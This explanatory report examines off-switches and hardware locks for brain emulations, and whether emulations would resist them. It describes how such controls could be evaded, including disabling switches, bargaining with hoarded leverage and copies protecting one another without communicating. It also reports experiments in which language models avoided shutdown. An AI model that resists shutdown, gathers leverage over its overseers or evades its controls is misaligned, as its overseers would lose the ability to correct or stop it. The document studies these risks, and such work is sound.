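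The hardware also has to change as the emulation learns. *A Comprehensive Workflow for General-Purpose Neural Modeling with Highly Configurable Neuromorphic Hardware* (2010) attributed the narrow focus of most neuromorphic projects mainly to the limited size of the devices and the difficulty of changing the cells and their wiring once they are in silicon. Newer designs were expected to be more flexible. Flexible chips would suit an emulation better but protect it less, because builders who can load a person's connections into a chip will probably want to read them out again for backups. With fixed wiring, a mistake like the teacher's could be permanent. With either kind of chip, her builders would have had her connections in ordinary files before they made the hardware.

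Some people expect a faithful emulation to need neuromorphic hardware, according to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025). If they are right, emulations will be harder to copy even without a purpose-built lock. But *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, describes current knowledge of how to build such systems as very limited, so nobody can yet say how much harder copying would be.

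### Encrypted state and secure chips

Encryption can protect an emulation on ordinary computers. The operators encrypt its state on disk, and a secure chip holds the key. Before using the key, the chip checks the software's digital signature and requests signed proof of identity from the other machines, a process called attestation. The state is readable only inside the approved processors.

When permission ends, the secure chip stops decrypting the emulation's state. The keyholder can also erase the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those a search could miss, such as forgotten backups and stolen disks. However, a copy that is already running holds its state unencrypted in the processors, so it continues until something else stops it.

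Parts of this system already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. Nvidia's H100 chip has keys fused into it at the factory, checks that its internal software is genuine and can produce attestation reports. Cloud companies use these features to keep customers' data private. An emulation would need thousands of processors, and according to Ansari the features did not yet work for a job spread over several, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support this.

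An owner with physical access to a chip may also be able to defeat the existing features. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report based on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, that today's secure chips were not designed to resist an untrusted owner with unsupervised access. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is unclear whether the keys in current chips are safe from physical attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the security challenges of on-chip verification "severe, unsolved".

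These doubts matter most when the attacker has the chip. Encryption protects very well against a thief who copies the engineer's files over a network, because the thief gets only scrambled data. It protects less well against a dishonest firm that runs the engineer on its own approved machines.

Even a perfect secure chip can't stop someone from running the emulation on another machine if they have a readable copy. The builders need readable data for months or years while they trace cells and correct errors, and they may keep the original state, several test versions and the scan. Anyone who obtained the scan could rebuild the emulation without the lock. The builders could reduce this risk by encrypting each image as it leaves the microscope and doing all later work on locked machines.

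Monitoring can also create readable copies, because an operator who exports the emulation's whole state to look for a fault makes a copy of the person. It would be safer to run the tests inside the locked machines and release only the results, such as firing rates and test scores. The builders could also destroy the scan once the emulation works, but they might need it later to correct a mistake in how they interpreted the teacher's neurons.

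### Permission that expires

An expiring permission can stop a copy that is already running. It works like the watchdog timer described earlier, but it is built into the chip, so it still works if someone steals the machine. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place, so the chip has to stop when it receives no signal.

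Petrie's design puts thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Each block controls something essential, such as part of the circuit that adds numbers or directs data. The process has four steps:

1. The block generates a new random number and sends it to the issuer, the body that grants permission.
2. If the issuer approves, it returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number.
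3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its stored allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy less than 1 per cent of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

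This design exists only on paper. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as having no working prototypes, and suspects that Petrie's blocks are too small to hold all the protection they would need. But licensing itself is already in use. O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. Paying customers, however, have less reason to defeat the lock than a pirate would.

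An emulation would need a gentler version. If some blocks stop before others, the chip may produce wrong results that could become part of the emulation's state. The lock should therefore warn the supervising software early enough for it to halt every chip at the same step and save the state. Slowing the chips is not enough to stop an emulation. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND to cut unlicensed chips to 1 per cent of their normal performance. That would ruin most AI training, but an emulated engineer who normally runs at 100 times human speed would still run at human speed.

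A licence that expires on a set date needs a clock that the chip's owner cannot change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among its requirements for time-based rules. Petrie avoids the need for a clock by counting operations, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise proposes giving each chip a limited number of calculations.

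Counting operations suits emulations particularly well because a second of experience takes roughly the same number of operations at any speed, so a limit on operations also limits experienced time. At a speed-up of 100, a licence that lasts one calendar day gives the engineer 100 days to carry out his plan, while a licence for one day's worth of operations gives him one day and runs out in about 14 minutes.

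With a short licence, even a harmless emulation stops whenever it can't reach the issuer for 15 minutes. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection. But if the issuer stopped renewing a three-day licence just after granting it, the emulated engineer could keep running for three days, which he would experience as 300 days.

People must also trust whoever issues the licences. In 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be located and shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia's chief security officer responded with a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware" (PC Gamer, *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*). Requiring several countries to approve each licence would prevent any one of them from controlling everyone's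 chips, but would also give each of them a veto.

### Licensing the places with enough computers

Governments could regulate the buildings that house the computers instead of the chips inside them. An authority would keep a register of every site large enough to run an emulation. Operators would report whose emulations they run, and inspectors would check the reports against customer records, power use and the machines themselves. If an emulation lost its permission, the operator would have to pause it and close the customer's account.

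This design needs the least new technology of the four. Ansari rates billing records, rough power monitoring, site inspections and account suspension as ready to use. Software that recognises the type of work a data centre is doing has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Nobody has trained such software to recognise human emulations, because none exist.

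The register has to be almost complete. If 1,000 sites could run an emulation and the register covers 99 per cent of them, it misses ten, and a pirate needs only one of them. The missing sites would also tend to belong to owners with something to hide.

Experience with AI chips is discouraging, because the authorities have lost track of a great many that they were trying to control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. That many H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could together hold about six emulations with spiking neurons. The smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many buildings, which would make them much less useful for running even one emulation.

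Location checks could fill some of the gaps. A server sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the signed reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

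A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to track their location or check the inventory. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

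The Chip Security Act would help find a chip but not stop it. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the committee's version accepts "periodic" audits, when inspections need to be a surprise. The same objection applies to emulations, because a firm with a week's notice could pause an illegal copy and store it elsewhere.

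### How close these locks are to working

Ansari's ratings from April 2026 show that the measures that could stop a chip are less developed than those that only watch it:

| Measure | Possible use with emulations | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections and suspension of cloud accounts | Enforcing site licences | Ready to use |
| Chip registers and location checks by software | Finding machines that could run a copy | Near-term |
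| Attestation | Decrypting only on approved machines | Near-term for ordinary commercial security, needs research against determined attackers |
| Off-switches inside chips | Stopping copies when permission expires | Needs research |
| Approval by several parties | Sharing control of the licences | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Meanwhile, AI companies are buying large numbers of chips without such locks. The delay matters less for emulation, since the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* do not expect human emulations soon.

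A lock is easiest to require while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this may change. If dozens of companies in rival countries can make such chips by the time emulation arrives, at least one may sell them without locks.

Ansari also argues that locks for AI treaties can be breakable, as long as breaking them costs commercial cheats more than complying would and tampering by a government leaves evidence. That standard makes sense for a treaty, because a country would need to alter thousands of chips and inspectors could catch it. It is too weak for an emulation's key, because an attacker who extracts the key once can decrypt the engineer and copy him to any number of unlocked machines. Discovering the tampering afterwards will not undo the copying.

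### What a lock costs the emulation

A lock that stops pirates from running an emulation can also stop people from rescuing it. If a flood threatens the approved data centre, the operators cannot move the teacher to another one unless somebody has approved it in advance. If her builders find the mistake in her model, they need permission to run the corrected software. O'Gara and colleagues point out that protective enclosures can also keep technicians from replacing a broken part.

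If the key could never leave one chip, the emulation would die when that chip failed. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, so an emulation that lived for 60 years would need about 20 generations of machines. The secure chip must be able to pass the key to an approved successor, and designers must protect that transfer as carefully as the key itself.

Some secure devices erase their keys when they detect tampering. If each of an emulation's 28,000 chips had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each year, the cluster would average almost three false alarms a year. If any one of them erased the only key, the emulation would probably be dead within months. An alarm should shut down the affected chip, and the emulation's master key should be stored separately.

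Backups of the key prevent this kind of loss but give thieves more places to look. A better method is to split the key into five shares so that any three can rebuild it and any two are useless. Suppose that over ten years each key or share has a 2 per cent chance of being lost and, separately, a 2 per cent chance of being stolen:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key for good | Chance that a thief obtains the key |
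|---|---|---|
| One key | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Five complete copies | About 1 in 300 million | Nearly 10 per cent |
| Five shares, any three of which rebuild the key | About 1 in 13,000 | About 1 in 13,000 |

The figures assume that accidents affect each share independently. If one company holds all five shares and goes bankrupt, they could all be lost together, so different organisations in different places should hold them. The emulation could choose a representative to hold one share. Three holders could still abuse their power by refusing to cooperate, which would keep the emulation switched off forever.

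### One laboratory and many firms

A single laboratory with one emulation could make a lock work reasonably well. It could buy all the chips, encrypt the scan from the first image onward and approve only two clusters, one of them for emergencies. Only a few dozen people might ever handle readable data. The laboratory could protect its own files without a treaty or a world register, but it would need one or the other to deal with a copy that had already leaked.

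If 200 firms run emulations and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking a readable copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. Firms would also want to move their emulations between data centres and change suppliers, so they would press for locks that accept many kinds of machine. A firm that skipped the lock would save money and avoid interruptions.

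Checking that a machine is approved is no longer enough when there are thousands of approved machines, because the engineer could copy himself from one lawful data centre to another and pass every time. The licence would have to name the emulation, the site and the number of copies allowed, and an issuer would have to keep track of millions of such licences. A fault at that issuer could pause a large part of the workforce at once. Several issuers with different keys would limit the damage, but each would be another place where a pirate might obtain a licence.

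A society with many emulations would need locks on almost every machine that could run one, including machines used to forecast weather or make films. Installing the locks would be much easier before the first emulation exists than after one has been stolen, because locks added later can't encrypt a readable copy that a thief already has.

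## How the emulation itself would respond to the switch

An emulation will usually know about the switches and locks on the machines running it, and have an opinion about them. It can't object once it is paused, so it has to act beforehand. It might hide its plans, plead with the keyholder or send a copy elsewhere. It might also accept the switch, as most patients accept that an anaesthetist will put them to sleep. Its response depends largely on the donor, because it inherits the donor's motives, including the wish to live.

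### The case for familiar motives

Salamon describes emulations as better understood than AI systems designed from scratch. People already know much about what frightens other people, what they resent and what they will tolerate. Salamon thinks this would let people prepare more of the safety measures before the technology arrives. For instance, a company could ask ordinary people what would make them accept a pause, and expect emulations to give similar answers.

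*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises three reasons Nick Bostrom gave in 2014 for thinking that emulation is a safer route to advanced AI than the alternatives. Humans and emulations would understand each other, because each could use ordinary empathy to predict the other. Emulations would have roughly human values. And because emulation needs massive investment in brain scanning, people would know it was coming and could prepare.

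A kill switch would be easier to use on an emulation that understands why it is being stopped or that shares human values. If the teacher is lucid enough to follow an explanation, her builders can tell her that they have found the fault and want to stop her while they correct it, and she has good reason to agree. An emulation with an ordinary conscience would also be reluctant to hurt many people just to avoid a pause.

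The donor can also agree to the switch before the scan. *Uploading Brain into Computer* raises the question of whether an emulation must honour a contract it had no part in signing. That may be hard to settle in law, but the emulation would at least have the donor's memory of signing and of why it seemed a good idea.

### The case against

An accurate emulation would reproduce the fear of death that evolution gave human brains, so it would probably try to preserve itself. Researchers disagree about whether a designed machine would do the same. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot ordered to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid shutdown because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Critics point out gaps in this argument, but the prediction about emulations doesn't depend on it.

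Most people argue, stall and bargain with the authorities rather than fight them to the death. The keyholder and the emulation understand each other, which helps both of them. The engineer knows which of his managers hates confrontation and who felt guilty after the last drill. He can offer to reveal where he left his spare passwords if the company promises not to delete him. A keyholder who refuses all bargains never gets that information, but always bargaining gives every emulation a reason to collect things to bargain with.

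*NeuroAI for AI Safety* finds a weakness in each of Bostrom's reasons. Humans may be unable to predict a simulation that runs much faster than they do. The values that emulations inherit may include aggression and a desire for power. Progress could also be faster than expected if rough simulations help build better ones. It still argues that emulations only need to be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement. That is a sensible standard for choosing between kinds of research, but it is little help to a keyholder dealing with one emulation.

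Values may also change after the scan. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that an emulated brain may be less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities are so different. An emulation's attitude to the switch could change even if its values stay the same. A 75-year-old donor with advanced cancer might sign the agreement cheerfully because they have little time left to lose. The emulation has no cancer and may expect to live for centuries, so it has far more to lose from being shut down.

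How people treat the emulation also matters. Hanson argues that groups who live and trade with everyone else rarely revolt, while slaves and other sharply segregated classes often have. He therefore thinks treating emulations as property would be especially unwise. If the keyholder also owns the emulation and uses the switch to settle disputes about work, this may provoke some of the resistance the switch is meant to deal with.

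### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would leave its own off switch working. In its model, a robot wants only what is good for a human, but doesn't know whether an act it is considering is good. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer by announcing the act and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

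Suppose that the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. The robot's options are worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best for the robot because the human presses the switch only when the act is bad, so the robot keeps the good outcome and avoids the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human decides rationally, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it thinks the act could turn out good or bad.

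The result depends on the human being a good judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose instead that the robot is 95 per cent sure the act is good and expects the human to make the wrong choice one time in ten. Acting at once is then worth 8.5 and deferring 8.45, so the robot does slightly better by ignoring the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise describes how a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to defer.

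Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

A fast emulation could easily come to see the person who holds its shutdown key the way an adult sees a toddler. At a speed-up of 100, an emulated engineer has worked on a problem for months by the time his manager has spent a day or two on it. He may be right that he understands it better, but he may be just as confident when he is wrong.

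### What an emulated person stands to lose

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a robot and the human who can switch it off have no underlying conflict of interest, and that any conflict comes from the difficulty of writing down what the human wants. Their robot loses nothing when it is switched off except the chance to do something useful. An emulated person has interests of its own, including staying alive.

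Let *L* be the cost of shutdown to the emulation, in the same units as before. Suppose the emulation cares about the human's interests as much as the robot does, but also about *L*. Deferring is now worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−*L*) = 6 − 0.4*L*

If the emulation disables the switch and acts, the result is still worth −2. Deferring is therefore better only while *L* is below 20.

By deferring, the emulation exchanges a 0.4 chance of causing a loss of 20 for a 0.4 chance of suffering a loss of *L*. Because the probabilities are equal, deferring is better only when *L* is below 20, the size of the harm. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer, but it isn't enough for an emulation that values its own life above the harm it might do.

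A person also has an option that the game leaves out, because the robot can hold back only by switching itself off. The emulation can disable the switch and then drop the plan, which is worth 0:

| Cost of shutdown to the emulation (*L*) | Defer | Disable the switch and act | Disable the switch and drop the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 20 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
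| 50 | −14 | −2 | 0 |

With this option, deferring is best only while *L* is below 15. Choosing the option does no immediate harm, but it leaves nobody able to stop the emulation next time. The limits are lower still if the keyholder has poor judgment. If the keyholder makes the wrong choice one time in four, deferring is better than acting at once only while *L* is below 10.

A robot's designers decide what it values, so they can try to leave survival out. An emulation would instead inherit its donor's fear of death, which nobody designed, and its builders may not know which neurons to change to remove it. If they did remove the fear, the result would no longer be an accurate emulation of the donor, and the change might wrong the person they had altered.

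*L* is negative for some emulations, such as the teacher, who is in severe pain and might beg the keyholder to use the switch. Hanson expected that brain models that were not quite good enough, for example in how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. A keyholder will therefore probably meet less resistance from an emulation like the teacher, although a confused emulation may panic at anything it doesn't understand.

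The engineer differs from the emulation in the game, which means well and is unsure whether it is about to do harm. He wants other people's machines for his own purposes and knows his employer would object, so he would learn nothing he needs to know from the keyholder's decision. Even if he didn't mind being shut down, he would have a reason to disable the switch, because a shutdown would end his plan.

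### A promise to restart

For an emulation that does mean well, the obvious way to lower *L* is to promise that a pause will be temporary. Suppose that permanent deletion would cost the emulation 200, and a pause followed by a restart would cost it 2 in missed time. If the emulation thinks the chance of a restart is *r*, then

*L* = 200 × (1 − *r*) + 2 × *r*

This is below 20 only if *r* is above about 91 per cent. If the emulation's loss from deletion is 2,000, it has to be more than 99 per cent sure of the restart, so a vague assurance from a manager won't be enough.

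Restarting the emulation after drills would help, since it would have seen the company keep its word. The company could also give an outside trustee a saved state and enough money to run it.

The promise is least convincing to the emulation that the keyholder most needs to stop. If the engineer's employer discovers his plan, it may never want him back, or it may restore him from a state saved before he thought of it. He would then survive, but without the plan or any memory of why he had wanted it. The company could promise him a hearing before it chose which state to restore. He might prefer that to nothing, but he would probably still rather escape.

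### Ending one copy among many

Some emulations may not regard the end of one copy as death. Hanson imagines an emulation that copies itself for a risky venture. The copy will probably fail, run out of money and lose the computer it runs on. Many people would refuse to take part because they dislike the prospect of dying this way. Others might see it as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only the memories formed since the copy was made.

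Shulman connects this attitude to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. A survey published in 2009 asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. As Shulman notes, the question concerns a person who has a successor, not a copy who is deleted while a sibling carries on. The first case seems easier, yet the philosophers were about evenly divided on it, even though the question was only hypothetical for them.

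An emulation could also accept deletion even if it believed that it would die. In Shulman's example, a soldier who would give her life for her country might do so repeatedly if other copies of her could take up her projects and commitments.

For a copy that thinks in either of these ways, *L* may be small at first, but it will probably grow. An hour-old copy loses only an hour of experience, but one that has worked in another city for five years may have friends and a marriage there that no other copy can take over. Shulman suggests that copies could agree to deletion after a limited time, before their values diverge. A short limit would keep the loss small, but the loss would still fall on the copy that has to honour the agreement.

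This comfort also depends on other copies surviving. A keyholder who wants to stop every copy of the engineer, because they all share his plan, threatens the reason each copy is calm about its own end. A copy that would calmly accept its own deletion might still do a great deal to protect the last saved state.

### The dangers of selecting for acceptance

Competition might spread this acceptance even if nobody wanted it for safety reasons. Hanson expects evolution among emulations to favour those who don't mind losing a copy, because they can take more profitable risks. Shulman describes another advantage. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

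However, an emulation that accepts deletion for the sake of its group may not obey anyone outside it. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A group that routinely deletes and replaces its members could rebuild them from saved states, so the threat might not deter it. For the same reason, an emulation that doesn't mind deletion is harder to deter with a kill switch.

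Emulations' willingness to die can also make them too useful to a bad keyholder. Shulman writes that a government could staff its army and police with copies of one loyal person, replacing each copy after it had worked briefly so that its views never changed. He thinks this could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. Human soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders after seeing the results of earlier ones, but these copies would be replaced before that could happen.

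### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers a more drastic way to lower *L*, which is to make shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI works inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments), with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak and the outer one is as strong as possible. If the AI can't reach the button, it pursues its second goal, doing useful work. If it is capable enough to be dangerous, it breaks out of the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

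Conitzer shows that this would prevent dangerous AI under four assumptions:

1. Any dangerous set of abilities is greater than some lesser set that is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
2. People test an AI with abilities in between before they build a stronger one.
3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. People then stop building stronger AI.

The third assumption fails for a copied mind. Most donors don't want anyone to switch them off, so the builders would have to choose a donor who wished to die or edit the emulation until it wished to die. Otherwise, an emulation would value its own survival for its own sake from the start. Conitzer mentions that an AI might begin to do so, and grants that such worries may sound fanciful.

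The second assumption is somewhat easier to meet with an emulation, because its operators can raise its speed and widen its access in small steps. The fourth is no easier, because it concerns people, and Conitzer worries that they might restart the system after a shutdown and make the button harder to reach. The engineer's employer could make the same mistake if it paused him, lost a week's revenue and resumed him with a less sensitive alarm.

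Conitzer also warns that people could become dependent on an AI that suddenly finds a way to shut itself down. An emulation could do something similar without escaping. If a hospital relied on an emulation that had grown tired of living, the emulation's owner might have to choose between losing the service and refusing to let the emulation stop.

Another of Conitzer's points applies especially to copies. An AI might expect others like it to probably make the same choice it does, and so decide to help them reach their goal, because its decision to help is evidence that they will help it. The AIs Conitzer describes would help one another shut down, but copies of the engineer could use the same reasoning to protect one another from the switch, without exchanging messages to agree on it.

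### Asking the emulation to stop

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual reasons for expecting AI to resist shutdown are weaker than they look. He distinguishes between what an agent prefers in general and what it prefers once someone makes a request. His dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running in general, but prefer to stop when a person asks.

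A shutdown request can change an agent's mind in two ways. It is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and it gives an agent that respects human wishes a reason to comply whatever the evidence. Thorstad is discussing designed agents, but both points apply well to emulated people, because humans already respond to requests this way. For example, drivers pull over for an ambulance, and audiences leave a theatre when staff tell them to.

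In the earlier calculation, the emulation defers to a reliable keyholder instead of acting at once as long as *L* is smaller than the harm it might do. If an urgent warning convinces it that the harm could be 200 instead of 20, it will accept a shutdown in which it loses up to 200. But an emulation that knows its owner is short of money may suspect that the emergency is an excuse to save on computing. The engineer will learn nothing from a warning, because he has already decided to cause the harm.

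Thorstad also questions whether self-preservation follows from an agent's other goals. An agent may have many goals, and some, such as concern for human welfare, may conflict with staying on. This objection is only partly relevant to an emulation, because the donor's fear of death doesn't depend on any other goal. But the donor's other goals can still outweigh that fear, as they do when a parent runs into a burning house to save a child.

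In tests of language models, which are a different kind of system from brain emulations, the wording of the instructions affected how often some models avoided being shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent or less in the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4.

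A team at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when the request included instructions for shutting down. It also disappeared when the models learnt that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. So at least some of the resistance seems to have come from unclear instructions. An emulated person would probably also respond better to a clear request, but is unlikely to find it reassuring that a more capable system will replace them.

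Thorstad's last objection is to training agents not to care how long they run. He discusses simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. After training, they are equally likely to choose the short game or the long one, even when the long one offers far more coins. A person who didn't care how long they lived would likewise have trouble planning next term's lessons. Builders could probably create such a person only by editing the donor's brain.

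Asking first gives a hostile emulation time to react. At a speed-up of 100, the emulated engineer would experience one minute's notice as an hour and 40 minutes. A keyholder could reasonably ask first if the emulation seems ill or mistaken, and pause it without warning if it seems hostile. The investigators could explain the decision when they resumed the emulation, perhaps at human speed and without a network connection.

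### Choosing the donor

Builders who can't design an emulation's motives can still choose whose motives to copy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a 2017 proposal by Daniel Eth to emulate particularly moral people. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy work out in more detail how to choose the first person to upload.

They want the donor to be a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is compassionate, dislikes conflict and has been happy with life for a long time. The donor should also care about other people's welfare and have little interest in power. They would exclude anyone with a significant brain injury, a conviction for a violent crime or certain psychiatric diagnoses, as well as people who work on the project and their close relatives.

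Selection would have three stages. Applicants from around the world would supply medical information and a short essay on why they want to be emulated. Those who passed would take personality tests made long and tedious to discourage the half-hearted. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed. This would show how they behave when they aren't trying to impress anyone, and give them time to withdraw.

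These criteria make sense if the aim is a kind emulation, but they leave out the donor's attitude to being switched off, and some may raise *L*. Happy people have a lot to lose, and Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy also favour self-direction, or choosing one's own thoughts and actions. The main benefit they offer the volunteer is a form of immortality, which will attract people who especially want to avoid death. Hanson also thought that many early emulations might be cryonics patients, who had paid to be frozen in the hope of revival.

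If scanning destroys the brain, however, a healthy volunteer probably believes that a copy is a good enough continuation of themselves, and so may be calmer about losing one copy while another survives. The selectors could ask candidates about this directly. They could also watch, during the months of living together, how candidates react when someone stops a project they care about without fully explaining why. Candidates who want to be chosen will try to react well, so a long stay would reveal more than an interview.

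Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy also want the first donor to be experienced in AI research and to understand its dangers. Such a person would see why a kill switch was necessary, but would also be unusually good at defeating one. Their preferred safeguard is to emulate a team of AI safety researchers at once, each from a different donor, in case one goes wrong. The others could run at the same speed as the faulty one and might notice a problem long before a human keyholder did.

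## Whether it is right to switch an emulation off

If an emulation is a person, a keyholder who deletes it may be killing someone, even if the emulation was dangerous and its donor agreed in advance. If it is just a program, deleting it harms only the people who relied on it or loved it. The keyholder will probably have to act without knowing which is true.

### Whether there is anyone to harm

Anders Sandberg began to think about this question one evening when he switched off his office computer and realised he was also deleting a neural network. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalls deciding that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he crushed as he walked across the floor, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

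*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals. As BioEdge reports it, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail, and researchers should therefore give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave pain out of the model. People may doubt that human emulations feel anything, but Sandberg likewise thinks it is better to assume that they do.

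He doesn't expect reasoning alone to settle the matter, and thinks useful evidence will start to come once researchers can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. That evidence may be weaker than he hopes. An accurate emulation follows the same rule as the donor's brain, so it will say it is conscious, as the donor would have, whether or not it feels anything.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives an argument for emulation consciousness that doesn't rely on the emulation's own claims. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job, and the person behaves normally throughout. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade or remain. It would be odd if replacing a single neuron switched it off. If it faded, the person might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing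 had changed. Chalmers finds both results hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would remain, and that a complete emulation would have it too. Someone who thinks that only living cells can be conscious may prefer to accept that consciousness would vanish suddenly or fade.

Philosophers disagree about whether a digital system could be conscious, but few treat the idea as absurd. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, while 22 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. For a detailed human emulation, Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance of consciousness and moral interests at 50 per cent or more. They consider anything below 1 per cent unreasonable, and note that even 1 per cent is far above the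 risk of serious harm that people accept from an airline.

Suppose a company wants to delete 500 copies of the teacher, and there is a 1 per cent chance that emulations are people. The expected number of deaths is five, but either all the copies are people or none are, so there is a 99 per cent chance of no deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 500. If the company has already deleted thousands of copies without any visible harm, it still has no more evidence about whether emulations are people.

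Too much caution can also hurt people. If emulations feel nothing, a keyholder who hesitates to stop the emulated engineer lets him harm people without protecting anyone. Pausing him greatly reduces this problem because it stops him at once without destroying him, which matters if he turns out to be a person.

### Emma

Bradley and Saad argue that it would be very hard both to make an advanced AI system safe and to treat it well, if it can be wronged. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company named OpenMind builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she can barely think. Engineers adjust her by trial and error, erase her memory when she makes choices they dislike, and trick her into believing that she has escaped, to see what she will do. They also roll her back to whichever earlier state works best. For much office work, that is a state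 in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. One stage of this treatment lasts about ten million years for her and just under two years for the engineers.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways OpenMind may wrong Emma: creating her for its own purposes, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her work, confining her, stunting her abilities, and giving her no say in the rules she lives under. They don't claim that her case is typical or that nobody could align such a system ethically.

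OpenMind deletes many versions of Emma, and Bradley and Saad argue that self-defence doesn't justify this. Many of those versions are too confused to threaten anyone. The later ones pose no immediate threat, so deleting them is like assassinating innocent scientists because they might one day misuse what they know. And if Emma is unusually dangerous, OpenMind made her so, knowing the risk.

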